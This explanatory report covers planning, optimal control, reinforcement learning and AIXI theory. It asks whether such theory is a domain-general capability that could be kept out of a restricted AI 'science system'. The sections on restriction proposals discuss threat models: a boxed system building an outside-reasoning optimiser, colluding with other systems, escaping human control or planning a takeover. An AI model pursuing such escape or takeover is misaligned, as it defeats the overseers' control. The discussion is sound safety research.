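# Planning, optimal control and reinforcement learning theory as domain-general capability

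## What the theory of sequential decisions is, and why some would keep it from a science system

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when outcomes are uncertain and each choice affects later ones. It includes dynamic programming, planning and search, optimal control, and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. Engineers use it to steer aircraft and run chemical plants, economists use it to model saving and investment, and AI researchers use it to train programs that play games. The American mathematician Richard Bellman gave the field much of its present form in the 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he described its subject as "multi-stage decision processes", in which a set of quantities describes the state of a system and somebody has to make decisions at certain times.

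Sequential decision theory is of interest in AI safety because several researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems with extensive knowledge of science and as little knowledge as possible of anything else. This report uses "science system" to mean an AI system that its designers restrict to mathematics, natural science and engineering. The theory is hard to classify under these proposals because it is ordinary applied mathematics but also, on one reading, a general method for achieving goals.

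### The basic definitions

A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is something the decision-maker can do in that state, and a reward is a numerical score for the immediate result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Rewards arrive over time, so the theory needs a way to add them up. The usual way is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t before summing, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A decision-maker with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward, and later rewards matter more as γ approaches 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.9 suits someone who expects to continue for about ten steps. The value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state if one acts well from then on.

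A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts these parts together. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the current state and action contain everything one needs to predict the next state, so the earlier history adds nothing. The decision-maker in an MDP also sees the state in full. Under these conditions the value function V obeys the Bellman equation:

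V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the highest total, among the available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected discounted value of the next state. This reduces a problem about an endless future to one about a single step. Given V, the best policy is to take the action that attains the maximum in each state.

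A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the decision-maker can see the full state of the world. The decision-maker receives only an observation, which may be noisy or incomplete. For example, a robot in a maze that sees a door may be at any of several doors. The decision-maker therefore has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

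Control engineers use different terms for the same ideas. They call the environment the "plant" and the decision-maker the "controller", and they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

### An instrument that drifts

Suppose a laboratory has an instrument that is either good or drifted. Running it while good gives a reward of 1, and with probability 0.1 it drifts before the next run. Running it while drifted gives a reward of 0.2, and it stays drifted. Recalibrating gives no reward and makes it good again. The discount factor is 0.9. When should the laboratory recalibrate?

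Value iteration solves this by repetition. It starts with a guess of 0 for the value of both states, puts that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get a better guess on the left, and repeats with the new guess. After k rounds, the results are the best achievable values with k steps left.

The first sweep counts only immediate reward, so a good instrument is worth 1 and a drifted one 0.2, and it is best to run the drifted instrument. On the second sweep, recalibrating the drifted instrument becomes the better choice, because it gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while running it gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Running the good instrument gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 1.83.

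| Sweep | Value when good | Value when drifted | Best action when drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | run |
| 2 | 1.83 | 0.90 | recalibrate |
| 3 | 2.56 | 1.65 | recalibrate |
| 10 | 6.01 | 5.09 | recalibrate |
| 50 | 9.13 | 8.21 | recalibrate |
| limit | 9.17 | 8.26 | recalibrate |

The limit is easy to check by hand. If the laboratory recalibrates after drift, then V(drifted) = 0.9 × V(good). Substituting this into the good state's equation gives V(good) = 1 + 0.891 × V(good), so V(good) = 1 / 0.109, or about 9.17. A laboratory that never recalibrated would get 6.21 from a good instrument and 2.00 from a drifted one. The best policy is to run the instrument while it is good and recalibrate only after it drifts.

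Planning only two steps ahead is enough to find this policy, though one step is too few. In the infinite-horizon version of the problem, recalibration is worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.20.

Being able to see whether the instrument has drifted matters more. Suppose the laboratory cannot tell, even from its results, so the problem becomes a POMDP. The laboratory can then track only the probability of drift, which rises with each run. The best policy is to recalibrate after every fifth run, when that probability has reached about 41%, and a freshly calibrated instrument is worth 7.60 instead of 9.17.

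### The same table under other names

The same calculation applies outside the case of an instrument. It could describe a ship whose hull is clean or fouled, with a voyage in place of a run and dry dock in place of recalibration, or a patient who is well or has relapsed and who spends each week at home or in treatment. If the six rewards and probabilities stay the same, the values are still 9.17 and 8.26, and the best policy is still to intervene only after the bad state appears. The theory was this general from the start, and in *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1955) traced its problems to economics, engineering, industry and the military.

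This generality is limited, however, because the mathematics can ignore the domain only after someone has reduced it to a table. The answer depends on facts the Bellman equation cannot supply, such as how fast barnacles grow or how often patients relapse. If a drifted instrument yielded 0.85 per run instead of 0.2, the laboratory should never recalibrate (the advice changes at about 0.83). Choosing the states also requires domain knowledge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design, partial observability and dynamics that change over time among the things that can break the MDP's assumptions. It also distinguishes dynamic programming, which requires knowing the dynamics in advance, from learning methods that estimate values from sampled experience.

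### Proposals to restrict what a system knows

The simplest of the proposals is called STEM AI. A developer would train a system purely on abstract problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a system's internal computations) to check that its computations concern nothing else. The aim is to make the system much worse at deceiving people by leaving it without a model of how they think. The benefits could still be very large, because problems like protein folding can be solved without understanding human psychology.

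A model restricted to reasoning about its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about what lies outside. The restriction must therefore cover any optimisation inside the system, either by preventing it or by making it short-sighted. Complete short-sightedness would harm performance, since a controller with γ = 0 would keep using a drifted instrument forever. Short-sightedness only about what lies beyond the current task would harm performance less, but it would leave planning within the task intact.

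*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives reasons for building AI systems without models of people. If a system that models human approval designs a city's mass transit, the plan may look good to inspectors because the system can predict what people will like. If the system has no such model, a good-looking plan is better evidence of a good plan, and inspecting it is what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They also worry that a bug can make a system fail in worse ways if it contains extensive knowledge of human preferences, and that a system that models people is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them.

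They concede that avoidance is difficult. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer, and it is less obvious how to make good use of a system that has no information about what people want.

Others think this is a bad tradeoff. Human oversight of a system's reasoning teaches the system about humans, so a developer who keeps it from modelling humans gives up one of the better ways to check what it is doing. The protection may also weaken as systems become more capable, because a vastly superhuman science system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and could do so quickly. Learning to reason from human examples is also probably far easier than learning to reason from scratch.

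Decision theory contains nothing about humans in particular, but a system that understands agents in general might act against its operator without ever learning that the operator is human. However, very strong science may require some reasoning about agents, in which case a strict exclusion would defeat its own purpose.

Drexler (2015) proposed a more detailed scheme in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A highly capable AI system would produce the most compact program that can still learn in an open-ended way ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). This program would contain almost no knowledge, and developers would teach copies of it only selected, audited material, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. The copies would become specialists, such as a theorem prover or a designer of hypersonic aircraft, each with little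 knowledge of language or politics.

Metering works because much knowledge is contingent. Nobody can deduce the vocabulary of a language they have never met, so a system that starts without it can only get it from outside. The same holds for most of biology and history, but not for mathematics. Drexler expected that even the minimal learner would have to retain, perhaps only implicitly, knowledge from the formal sciences, which in his table of disciplines are mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Sequential decision theory belongs under those headings.

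In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested keeping expert knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as persuasion and hacking, out of a narrow AI system. A safe general-purpose system (their "Scientist AI") could write synthetic training data for the narrow one, in a domain chosen to exclude that knowledge. They argued that such a narrow system could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its own field. They left open the possibility that it might collude with other systems that have the missing skills, or find a way to build a more capable version of itself. They also treated long-term planning as a danger in its own right, since any plan for taking control of humanity would presumably be complex and slow. They listed a short planning horizon among the possible precautions.

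### The worry, and the case against it

These schemes mostly withhold knowledge of particular subjects, such as people, languages, politics, persuasion or hacking, but planning theory isn't tied to any subject. A filter that removed human content from the training data would let through both the Bellman equation and the instrument table. Suppose the two states are relabelled again, as a fraudster's account that a bank trusts or has flagged, and the two actions are to use the account or to spend a turn replacing it. The same policy then gives advice on fraud. Drexler recognised the difficulty in his own scheme: "Modes of means-ends analysis form a continuum", he wrote, and that continuum includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

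The opposite view is that the theory is empty without a world model, meaning whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. The fraudster's table helps only someone who knows how often banks flag accounts and what a flagged account can still be used for. Without that knowledge, all that remains is the observation that one should replace things when replacing them is worth it. Drexler's argument about plans also supports this view. A specific plan aimed at the outside world has to contain a good deal of contingent information, which is the kind metering keeps out.

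How reassuring this is depends on how hard it is to get a world model. In Go, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the world model is nine rules that fit on a page of code, and the hard part is computing good play from them. They make the same point about physics, where the laws are short but their consequences take a lot of computation to work out. In such domains, the main difficulty is planning and inference. Dealing with a bank's fraud department seems to be the reverse, because the model consists of many local facts that no one can derive. So the theory probably adds most in the fields where a science system is supposed to work and least in the fields where people fear it. This may change over time, because a system that can act and observe may be able to learn the missing model for itself.

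Two questions remain. The first is whether sequential decision theory amounts to a domain-general capability, an ability to pursue goals in environments that nobody specified in advance. The second is whether developers could leave it out of a science system without harming the science and without the system rederiving it. A yes to the first question would not settle the second, since the theory might be general and still be impossible to remove. It might also be easy to remove, but with little benefit from doing so.

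### Three things that "knowing" can mean

Both questions also depend on what it means for a system to know the theory. It could mean being able to state the Bellman equation and prove that value iteration converges, as a student might. It could mean being skilled at planning, like a good chess player or an experienced dispatcher who has never seen the equation. Or it could mean running a planning loop, a process that repeatedly observes, predicts, chooses and acts in pursuit of a goal.

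Any of these can occur without the others. The student may know the theory and still play terrible chess. A neural network can instantly propose a strong chess move without explicit search, which Bengio and colleagues describe as implicit planning, and without being able to state a theorem. A simple laboratory controller could run a loop all day, predicting drift and ordering recalibrations, with no other knowledge.

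Removing textbooks and papers from the training data most directly affects the kind of knowledge a student of the theory has. Skill at planning can also come from practice on problems or from imitating people who plan well. Whether a system runs in a loop of acting and observing the results depends mainly on how somebody connects it to the world. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build such a loop around a system that only answers questions. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer, and feed back what happened.

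## AIXI: what fully general planning would be

The instrument example worked because somebody had already written down the states, rewards and probabilities. A fully general planner would not need to be given these. The best-known description of such a planner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition, which nobody can run, of how an agent with unlimited computing power would act in an environment it initially knows nothing about.

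In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) built AIXI from two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction supplies probabilities when they aren't. AIXI keeps the Bellman equations but replaces the true probabilities with Solomonoff's.

### The formula, piece by piece

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. AIXI uses the history, the full record of these exchanges, in place of an MDP's state. It therefore needs no Markov assumption, and something that happened at step 1 can still matter at step 1,000.

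AIXI then considers programs that could have produced this history. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI excludes every program whose output would have differed from the actual history.

Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, and researchers call it a universal prior because it gives some weight to every computable environment.

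The last step is to plan. In the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the next action is:

arg max over aₜ of Σ over oₜrₜ … max over aₜ₊ₘ of Σ over oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ of [ rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ ] · Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The final sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ, meaning that q reproduces the past and would go on to produce one particular future. The bracket is the total reward in that future, and m sets the horizon. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might do next. Each max selects the agent's best action at that point, given what it has seen by then. The "arg max" picks the immediate action with the highest total. The alternating max and Σ are the Bellman equation written out step by step, without discounting and with program weights in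 place of p(s′ | s, a).

Hutter thought that the horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. He gave the example of an agent that can take l consecutive days of holiday if it first works for √l consecutive days. Only holidays bring reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100. If there is no final day, working a little longer first always looks better, so the agent works forever and gets no reward.

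### Two buttons and three programs

Suppose an agent faces a green button and a red one, and only three programs are in the running.

| Program | Length | Weight | Green pays | Red pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 5 | 10 |

The agent presses green and receives 5. This rules out A, although A was the shortest. B has four times the weight of C, so the agent now gives B a probability of 80% and C 20%.

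If only one press remains, green is better, because it gives 5 while red gives 2 on average. With N presses left, always pressing green gives 5N. Trying red first gives 10N if C is true, and 5(N − 1) if B is true, because the agent then goes back to green. The average is 6N − 4, which is more than 5N whenever N is above 4. So the agent should try red if it has at least five presses left. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because this calculation already includes the value of finding out what red does.

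Add a program D, in which green gives a reward of 5 until someone presses red, after which both buttons give 0 forever. If D is 6 bits long, red is worth trying only if at least nine presses remain. But program lengths depend on the choice of U, and some machine can express D in a single bit. On that machine, D has a probability of 76% after the first press, and red is not worth trying at any horizon. Pressing green won't change this, because B, C and D all predict the same result.

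### What can be proved

Veness and colleagues show that in any computable environment, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions, added up over the agent's whole life, total at most K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is less than 700, however long the agent runs. The bound covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent takes, not the actions it passes up.

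Acting well is harder than predicting well. Hutter described two environments in which the first action leads irrevocably to heaven (reward 1 forever) or hell (reward 0 forever), and which differ only in which action leads where. No agent can do well in both. In another example, one action out of a very large number is correct and all the others earn nothing. Any agent has to try them one by one, so the number of errors can grow like 2^K. If the correct action is a 20-bit code, even AIXI can need about a million attempts.

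Hutter therefore conjectured that AIXI is universally optimal, and proved a weaker property, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this property is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that responds identically to both until they first act differently, then gives the first policy a reward of 1 for ever and the rival 0 for ever. The rival therefore does worse in that environment. The same argument applies to a policy of doing nothing.

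### Priors that ruin the agent

The same paper turned the problem with program D into a theorem. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. This "dogmatic prior" gives a high weight to an environment that sends the agent to hell for any departure from the policy, and the agent never sees evidence against this while it follows the policy. If the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets a third of them right, AIXI will also get a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The dogmatic prior doesn't have this effect on an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent doesn't take later rewards into account.

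Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of the machine U can make the difference between nearly the best and nearly the worst possible performance for AIXI. In prediction alone, changing U adds at most a constant number of errors.

One defence is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agreed that they are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One possible test is whether a machine can imitate an ordinary one using few extra bits. The dogmatic machine passes this test, needing only ten extra bits if the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward. As an exception, they noted that a Bayesian agent does converge to optimal behaviour in MDPs where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided its horizon keeps growing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that added exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can alleviate the wider problem.

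Even without an adversarial prior, AIXI can fail to learn what it needs. Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment it would eventually act optimally on average. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, gives the key idea of the proof, which is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. At some point it expects to lose more reward than it would gain from another experiment, and it never discovers what it has missed by then.

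This is not obviously a defect. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually is doomed if the world contains traps, because it has to keep trying dangerous things. AIXI may stop trying them because it judges the risk too high.

### The cost of running it

AIXI is incomputable because it has to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine what all of them will print. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that it is not even limit computable, meaning no procedure can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's action. A version that only has to get within a chosen margin of the best value is limit computable.

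Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the resulting reward. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their own value. At every turn, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

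Judged by these stated rewards, AIXItl is at least as good as any single program within the limits that has such a proof. Each decision takes time on the order of t × 2^l. Checking the proofs takes even longer, but is done only once. With l = 100, less than 13 bytes of code, there are about 10^30 programs to run. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years for each action. Hutter acknowledged that he had moved the problem of AI to a different level, but argued that reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" was still progress.

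### Approximations, then and now

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is useful here because its learning and planning parts are separate. For learning, it replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones (at most 96 in these tests). For planning, it replaced the full calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends most of its computation on the promising ones.

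The same agent learned eight small problems from scratch, including mazes, noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker, and came close to optimal play in all of them given enough experience and search. It needed 2,500 steps of experience for one of the mazes and five million for the poker. Veness and colleagues also tried it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The agent needed forced random moves to explore enough, and they did not expect it to cope with real images or sound.

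Recent work on universal agents is mostly theoretical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper limit of a scale of "universal intelligence", which measures expected reward across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. It describes existing approximations of AIXI as still impractical. AIXI ranks highest on this scale by definition, and Leike and Hutter had already shown that the scale depends on the choice of U as much as AIXI does.

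Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, showed that a universal agent doesn't have to plan the way AIXI does. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. It doesn't simulate its environment or search through possible futures. They proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, assuming that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the correct predictor depends on how AIQI itself behaves. The known way to satisfy it uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, so AIQI is no closer to being a usable program than AIXI.

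### General agents contain world models

Kim and Lee concluded that optimal behaviour in the limit does not require an explicit world model. This seems to conflict with Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, who proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assumed an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Anyone who can query such an agent can then work out every transition probability P with an error of at most:

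√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses bets to infer what the agent has learned about its environment. With the instrument that drifts in one run out of ten, the agent must bet, by its first action, on whether the instrument will drift at most k times or more than k times in its next hundred runs from the good state. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome, so as k rises its choice switches at around k = 10, which gives an estimate of the drift probability. If the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals, then by the formula the error in this estimate is no more than 0.045.

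Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agent mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, and showed that success at a smaller set of goals is enough.

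The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve, because their behaviour may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For other agents, the theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

This last point removes most of the conflict with Kim and Lee. AIQI has no component that predicts observations, but its choices could still implicitly encode a model. It also pursues a single reward, whereas the theorem is about agents that accept many different goals. Some of the disagreement is over the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

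The theorem supports the earlier point about the bank's fraud department. A science system could not reliably do long and varied tasks there without a good model of how the department works, however much planning theory it had learned.

### How much of the work the formula does

On one reading, AIXI specifies a general pursuer of goals in a single line of mathematics. This seems right as a specification. The formula isn't specific to any domain, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it from rewards to any continuous utility function, so it isn't tied to one kind of goal. On the other reading, the line contains no usable know-how, because all of AIXI's ability comes from the prior and the computation.

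Leike and Hutter's results favour the second reading. They kept the planning rule and changed only the prior, and performance ranged from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst. Veness and colleagues instead kept what their agent had learned and replaced its tree search with a cruder planner, which also simulated the future but chose its later moves at random. The results were the same or almost the same on most of the eight small problems. They suspected that an accurate model mattered more than multi-step planning in these problems.

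The one large exception was Extended Tiger, a problem in which the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up, and only then open a door. The average reward per step was 3.97 with the tree search and −0.97 without it. In the button example, too, an agent with the same weights that looked only one press ahead would never try red. Planning therefore helps when the right steps have to come in the right order, but it needs a good model.

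Hutter doubted that a robot could learn everything from scratch. It might work perfectly until its battery ran out, and by then it would be too late to learn about recharging. He concluded that a robot needs some built-in abilities just to survive.

Knowledge also reduces the exponential number of attempts that trial and error can require. Hutter pointed out that the 2^K bound applies only to what the agent has yet to learn, so earlier observations of any kind can lower it. Finding a 20-bit code takes up to about a million attempts, but an agent that has read a document containing 15 of the bits needs at most 32. The agent uses the same planning rule in both cases. This suggests that a science system would benefit a good deal more from reading documents about the outside world than from reading Hutter's work.

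## How hard planning is to compute

An ordinary planner solves a much easier problem than AIXI, because it starts with a correct model of one environment and only has to work out what to do there. Even so, computer scientists have proved that most versions of this problem are very hard in the worst case. How much this matters depends on how often the worst case occurs.

### Classes of difficulty

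Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with n, the length of the input.

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one.
- PSPACE limits the memory to a fixed power of n, but not the time.
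- EXPTIME allows an exponential amount of time, such as 2^n steps.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it in every case, however much time and memory it has.

When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, uses finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another as an example of an NP problem. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every possible group.

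A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in the class. The table lists the main results about planning.

| Problem | Difficulty | Is it certain that the worst case is slow? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | P-complete | no, it is fast |
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | only if P ≠ PSPACE |
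| MDP in a compact description | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| POMDP, finite horizon, no observations | NP-complete | only if P ≠ NP |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | undecidable | yes |

The last column differs because mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, but not that it differs from NP or PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field expects that it differs from those too. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. In November, AI systems proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-standing "warmup" for P versus NP.

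In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The improvement makes little practical difference, because √log n is still below 4 for a million variables.

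### The curse of dimensionality

An MDP whose states are all listed is easy to solve because the work scales with the length of the list. Each sweep of value iteration looks at every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million combinations, which takes a computer less than a second. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that these problems are P-complete, so spreading the work over many processors probably can't speed it up much unless every action has only one possible outcome.

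The list of states can be extremely long. If a laboratory has 10 instruments, each either good or drifted, there are 2^10 = 1,024 states. With 100 instruments there are about 10^30, and a single sweep at a billion states per second would take about 40 trillion years. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The laboratory may be able to avoid it. If it can recalibrate any number of instruments at once, each instrument is a separate two-state problem, and 100 good ones have a total value of 100 × 9.17 = 917. If its only technician can recalibrate just one instrument per round, the problem can't be split this way because the decisions affect each other. But if the instruments are identical, 101 states are enough, because only the number of drifted instruments matters. With one technician and 100 different instruments, neither shortcut works. The Bellman equation is the same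 in all these cases, and the reductions in computation come from facts about the laboratory.

### Short descriptions, long plans

In practice people describe some variables and how each action changes them, rather than writing out 10^30 states. In classical planning, the simplest problem of this kind, the planner sees the whole state, every action works as expected, and the aim is to reach a state with certain properties. In STRIPS, a notation from 1971, each action has preconditions and effects. For example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and has nothing on top of it. Afterwards C is on the table and A has nothing on top of it.

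Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. With 100 yes-or-no conditions, the shortest plan can have up to about 10^30 steps, but a program can check whether a plan exists without storing it. The program can try every possible halfway state, check whether each half of the plan is possible, and split the halves again. This takes about 100 levels of splitting, and the program can reuse its memory after each check.

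The problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE because STRIPS actions can simulate a computer. Bylander represented the computer's memory with conditions and each step of its program with a few actions, so a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly determine the outcome of any computation that needs only a modest amount of memory, even one that runs for 10^30 steps.

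Bylander found that only very severe restrictions make the problem easier. Limiting each action to two preconditions and two effects is not enough. One of the easy cases is a slightly modified version of the blocks world, where a planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is still NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP).

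Planning is harder to compute when actions have uncertain outcomes. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig twice, then build" succeeds 43.75% of the time. The plan "dig until there is a moat, but at most three times, then build" succeeds 46.9% of the time and takes less digging on average. A good plan therefore has to depend on what happens, and with n binary variables it may need instructions for 2^n states.

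In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. It can be solved in exponential time because a program can write out all the states and solve the resulting MDP. It is also as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, because a plan that must succeed for certain has to handle every possible outcome, much as a chess player has to handle every possible reply, and this can go on for an exponential number of moves. If plans can have only a polynomial number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Littman and colleagues also studied the problem with plans limited to about the length of the problem description, since nobody could write down or use an exponentially long one. Finding a good plan of this kind is still at least NP-hard.

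### Hidden states

In an MDP, two histories that lead to the same state are interchangeable, so a planner can store one value for both. In a POMDP, those two histories may lead to different beliefs, and the best next action may differ. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 observation histories, so there are 2^1023 possible policies, or about 10^308.

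Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete by encoding a logic problem as a POMDP. The logic problem has many clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "x is true or y is false". The environment picks one clause at random and hides the choice from the decision-maker. The variables are then set in turn, alternately by the decision-maker and at random, and the decision-maker wins if the hidden clause is true. Because it doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be sure of winning only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the random variables are set. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

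Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even unlimited computation in advance probably wouldn't let an agent follow an optimal policy efficiently in every POMDP. Training a neural network is computation in advance, so a network of moderate size probably can't act optimally in every POMDP, however long it is trained.

With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that does better than a given threshold. Even a POMDP with two states has infinitely many belief states, because a probability can be any number between 0 and 1. The digits of such a number can store unlimited information, so a suitable POMDP can simulate a computer with unlimited memory, and no program can always determine what such a computer will do. A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one that beats the threshold if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't.

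Discounting makes this less serious because, when γ is below 1, a planner can ignore everything beyond some horizon and still come within any chosen margin of the best value. Without discounting, even approximating the best value can be undecidable.

### Sparse sampling and tree search

A planner can also avoid the long list of states by planning only from its current state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) assumes that the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The planner runs the simulator C times for each action, then does the same from each resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and choosing the action with the highest average. It takes the best first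 action and repeats the process from the state it reaches.

With k actions, the running time is about (kC)^H. It doesn't depend on the number of states, and the method works even if there are infinitely many. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

The difficulty now comes from the horizon. Suppose there are two actions, rewards of at most 1 and ten samples per action. If γ is 0.5, all rewards after the fifth step are worth less than 0.1 in total, and a tree of that depth has about 3 million branches. If γ is 0.9, the same precision takes 44 steps and about 10^57 branches. A formal guarantee requires far more than ten samples per action. Kearns and colleagues proved that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. A 20-bit code like the one AIXI had to guess shows why.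 If the planner enters it one bit at a time and only the full code gives any reward, the simulator's output doesn't indicate whether the earlier bits are right until the last one is entered.

These figures can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem. The instrument example also had a γ of 0.9, but looking two steps ahead was enough to find the best policy.

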